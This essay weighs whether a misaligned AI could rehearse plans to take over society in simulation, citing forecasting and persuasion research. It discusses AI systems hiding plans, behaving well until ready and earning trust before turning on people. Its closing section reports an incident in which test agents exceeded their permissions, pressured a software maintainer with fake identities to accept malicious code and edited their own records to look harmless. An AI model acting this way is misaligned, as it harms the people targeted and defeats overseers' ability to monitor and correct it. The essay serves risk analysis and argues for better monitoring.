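In Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee describes an argument by one of his readers, Isaac King. King argues that the real world, like chess, follows simple deterministic rules, but that these rules are the laws of physics and allow many more possible moves. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. King thinks an AI system could similarly learn to solve many real problems by training on data from a simulation of the physical world.

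Simple rules can still require far too much computation to simulate. An exact description of just 30 electrons on a coarse grid with ten points along each dimension of space takes about $10^{90}$ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could simulate a parliament this way, so a rehearsal would have to use simplified people and institutions, and the laws of physics don't specify how to simplify them.

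Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, puts more weight on reasoning. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that a system much smarter than people could learn from much less evidence than they need. Mathematics gives this some support, since an ideal yes-or-no observation rules out half of the remaining possibilities, and twenty such observations could single out one possibility among about a million. People learn far less than that from most of what they see.

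The observations have to distinguish between the possibilities. If a million theories about how courts will treat a new kind of regulation all agree about past cases, a more intelligent reader still can't tell from them which theory is right.

Yudkowsky cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as his example of what computation can achieve. It made great progress on a problem that critics had suggested might be too hard even for a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human. AlphaFold 2 learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had already measured, so it is good evidence that computation can replace many further experiments once there is a large record of similar ones. But there is no such record of governments reacting to an AI system that has turned against them.

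Participants in an online forum discussed a related case, in which developers keep an AI system inside a simulated world. One claimed that the system could do any slow planning there, as long as it could tell realistic history from obviously fake history. Another replied that a system trained mostly on artificial data would have no reason to suspect that the real world was different. Someone responded that a system able to handle real problems would probably also be good at recognizing a simulation. If so, it could plan without doing anything people would see, but it would still have to find out whether the plan worked.

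### Why others doubt it

Timothy Lee accepts that simulation works for some physical tasks and cites the robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube. But he points out that a program that wins at chess on a computer has won a real game, whereas one that drives well in simulation has solved a different and probably easier problem than driving on a real road. In 2021, the self-driving car company Waymo said that its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. When Lee wrote, its cars still had trouble following directions from police officers. He argues that to simulate an officer accurately, Waymo would also have to simulate the officer's brain.

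Planners also need facts that nobody can deduce. A government preparing for war would need to know the other side's morale and whether it had secret weapons, and it can't hold practice wars to collect data. Even a rocket simulation could leave out an important cause of failure. Engineers who could build a simulator that reveals a particular design mistake would probably already understand the mistake well enough to avoid it.

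Sokolsky makes a similar argument about technology in a reply to Yudkowsky, *Contra EY* (2022). Inventions with little earlier research to build on have taken decades of trial and error. The Wright brothers needed 4 years to build a working aeroplane, and mass production took another 23. An AI system would depend on people to carry out its experiments, and Sokolsky expects it to need them for at least 30 years. If its plan failed during that time, people would turn against every machine capable of running such a system.

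Commenters objected that some inventions were delayed because better materials weren't yet available or because no one was interested, and that an AI system with willing human helpers could work faster. The examples are also physical inventions, so they are weak evidence of how long it takes to learn to influence an institution.

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman (2022) doubt that greater intelligence helps much with long-term plans. Forecasts get worse the further ahead they extend, until even the best model does no better than a simple rule of thumb, as with the weather. They believe that business and politics are similar. An AI engineer might therefore be far better than a human one, while an AI chief executive would have a much smaller advantage, if any.

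They support this with scores from the Swedish army's entrance tests. Men who ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and doctors 1.2 above. This is weak evidence about AI, since companies choose leaders for many reasons, and differences among people may not show what a system far outside the human range could do.

Barak and Edelman also explain why long plans are hard to learn by trial and error. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, about 37% of 100-step attempts avoid dead ends, but only about 0.004% of 1,000-step attempts do, so the learner almost never sees a long plan succeed. A learner in the real world can't return to an earlier position and try another move, as a chess program can. A simulator would make this possible, but what the learner discovered would be true only of the simulated society.

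They add that a misaligned system would face people with powerful AI tools of their own. Those people could presumably rehearse too, for example by testing their defences against thousands of simulated attacks.

### What randomization would add

Neither side invokes domain randomization in these arguments. Timothy Lee discusses the Rubik's cube hand without mentioning that its simulated training environments varied. Barak and Edelman come closest when they call for research on how noise and unpredictability affect reinforcement learning.

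Randomization would answer some of the doubts. A system that doesn't know an army's morale can rehearse with many levels of morale and look for a plan that works at most of them. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also trained a driving policy among randomized drivers with no recordings of human driving. Their result seems to weaken Lee's claim that realistic simulation requires a lot of real data, although they tested the policy only in simulated traffic.

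Randomization can't reveal a cause of failure that nobody has put into the simulator. Rehearsal would work for a misaligned system only if the same five premises held as for any other planner, and independence and recovery would be especially difficult to satisfy. People who discover a hostile plan will try to defeat it, so the simulation would have to include deliberate opposition. A system that people shut down after its first mistake can't use that mistake to learn which world it is in. Language models could play the people, but simulated customers have been more cooperative than real ones, so a system that rehearsed with simulated people might well become overconfident.

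### Failures that nobody notices

Even if the doubters are right that no AI system can rehearse such a plan reliably, people might not see an early failure. A system that can detect that its rehearsals are unreliable may wait, and people would see only good behaviour.

The doubters can reply that some systems will misjudge how ready they are. Suppose 50 systems each need 20 months of preparation, but their own estimates vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 4 months. The system with the lowest estimate would act after about 11 months on average, well before it was ready. Such a premature attempt protects people only if there are many such systems, they act separately, and people treat the first failure as a warning about the rest.

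A failed attempt can also go unnoticed. If an AI adviser recommends a supplier for its own hidden reasons and the finance committee chooses another, the committee sees only an ordinary recommendation that it didn't follow, while the adviser has learned something about the committee.

Some plans need very little prediction. The company that rents out filters for inspection days only has to know that factories want to pass inspections, so it doesn't need a model of parliament or public opinion. Similarly, an AI system that makes itself useful can expect people to give it more responsibility. Sokolsky predicts a version of this in which an AI system spends decades earning people's trust and running experiments with their approval, and turns on them only once it no longer needs them. All the trial and error that Sokolsky considers necessary would take place in the open, but people would think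 it was research for their benefit.

AI systems can also learn about society from their ordinary work, because companies already give them a lot of data in emails, meeting notes and requests for advice. This weakens Timothy Lee's argument that AI systems would have to gather real-world data by the same slow methods as everyone else. However, this routine data shows how an organization handles normal requests, and the organization may behave very differently once it suspects an attack. Developers may also teach AI systems the relevant skills on purpose. *The bullseye framework* argues against AI doom and predicts that advanced AI will be especially flawed at things it was not meant to do. A commenter replied that developers may train such systems in strategic planning and in getting people to do what the systems want.

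The number of failures people notice depends partly on what they monitor. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, recommend methods such as auditing systems, monitoring them in real time and limiting each system's access to what its task requires. If better monitoring raised the chance of noticing each failure from 2% to 20%, the chance of missing all ten failures in the earlier example would fall from 82% to 11%. Better monitoring would help even if rehearsal turned out to work fairly well.

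### Persuading individuals

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance limits how well anyone can do either task, and that skilled people are already close to that limit. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, describes these predictions as already falsified or soon to be.

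The evidence on AI forecasting is still largely anecdotal. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes developers who say their AI forecasters are beating prediction markets and the stock market. The blog's author believes them, but these are personal reports rather than controlled tests. Even an excellent election forecaster could be a poor planner, because planners need to know how people would respond to actions nobody has taken yet.

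*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better test of persuasion, based on nearly 19,000 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, an AI system or a human tried to change the participant's opinion of a British policy. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The human persuaders included elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The table gives the average change in agreement compared with a neutral conversation.

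| Persuader | Change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising with the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 13 |

The AI systems wrote much longer messages and replied almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems' advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI system raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers.

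The AI systems were general-purpose and had not practised on the participants. In the opinion experiments, they were instructed to use a strategy that had worked in earlier experiments. Ordinary training and openly published research were therefore enough to make them better than experts, which undermines the idea that an AI system could acquire such a skill only through visible failures.

The results don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, because changing an opinion or giving away £1 is hardly acting against one's own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had already raised this objection to an earlier test in which people could give up a £20 bonus. Most of the effect also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the opinion experiments, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9,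 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

Skill with individuals also does not show skill with institutions. In one comparison, 48% of participants who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with at most 34% for any group of human persuaders. These rates can be applied to a hypothetical committee of five opponents who each talk to a persuader alone and change their minds independently.

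| What approval requires | AI persuader | Human persuader, at the highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| One particular member | 48% | 34% |
| A majority of the five | 46% | 22% |
| All five | 2.5% | 0.5% |

The AI system's relative advantage grows when more members must agree, but a unanimity rule would still stop it nearly every time. Real committee members also talk to one another, check facts and may take months to decide, by which time much of the effect could have faded. However, an AI system could talk to them repeatedly, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether this would sustain the effect.

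### The maintainer who refused

An incident in July 2026 involved a small institution, an open-source software project. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which also supported the persuasion study, was testing AI agents on a computer security challenge and had given them internet access and turned off some safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organizations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into the project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes to accept. The maintainer refused.

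The incident shows that a capable AI agent can fail against a simple procedure in which a person reviews each change before accepting it, but not how often such pressure would fail. AISI says the margin between success and failure was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier. The agent also seems to have been improvising, so the incident is not evidence about plans a system has rehearsed. AISI cannot yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real.

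The incident is mixed evidence about visible failure. The maintainer caught the code, and AISI stopped the tests within an hour of a security alert. But the behaviour had begun three days before the alert. AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran, so the alert came from general monitoring of data traffic. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One agent also left behind material that later agents found and used, so a failed attempt can still help the next one.

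AISI responded by tightening internet access and introducing real-time monitoring, as the doubters would expect after a visible failure. It is also auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time. That audit could provide a first rough estimate of $d$, the chance that people notice such a failure, at least for failures the auditors can recognize.
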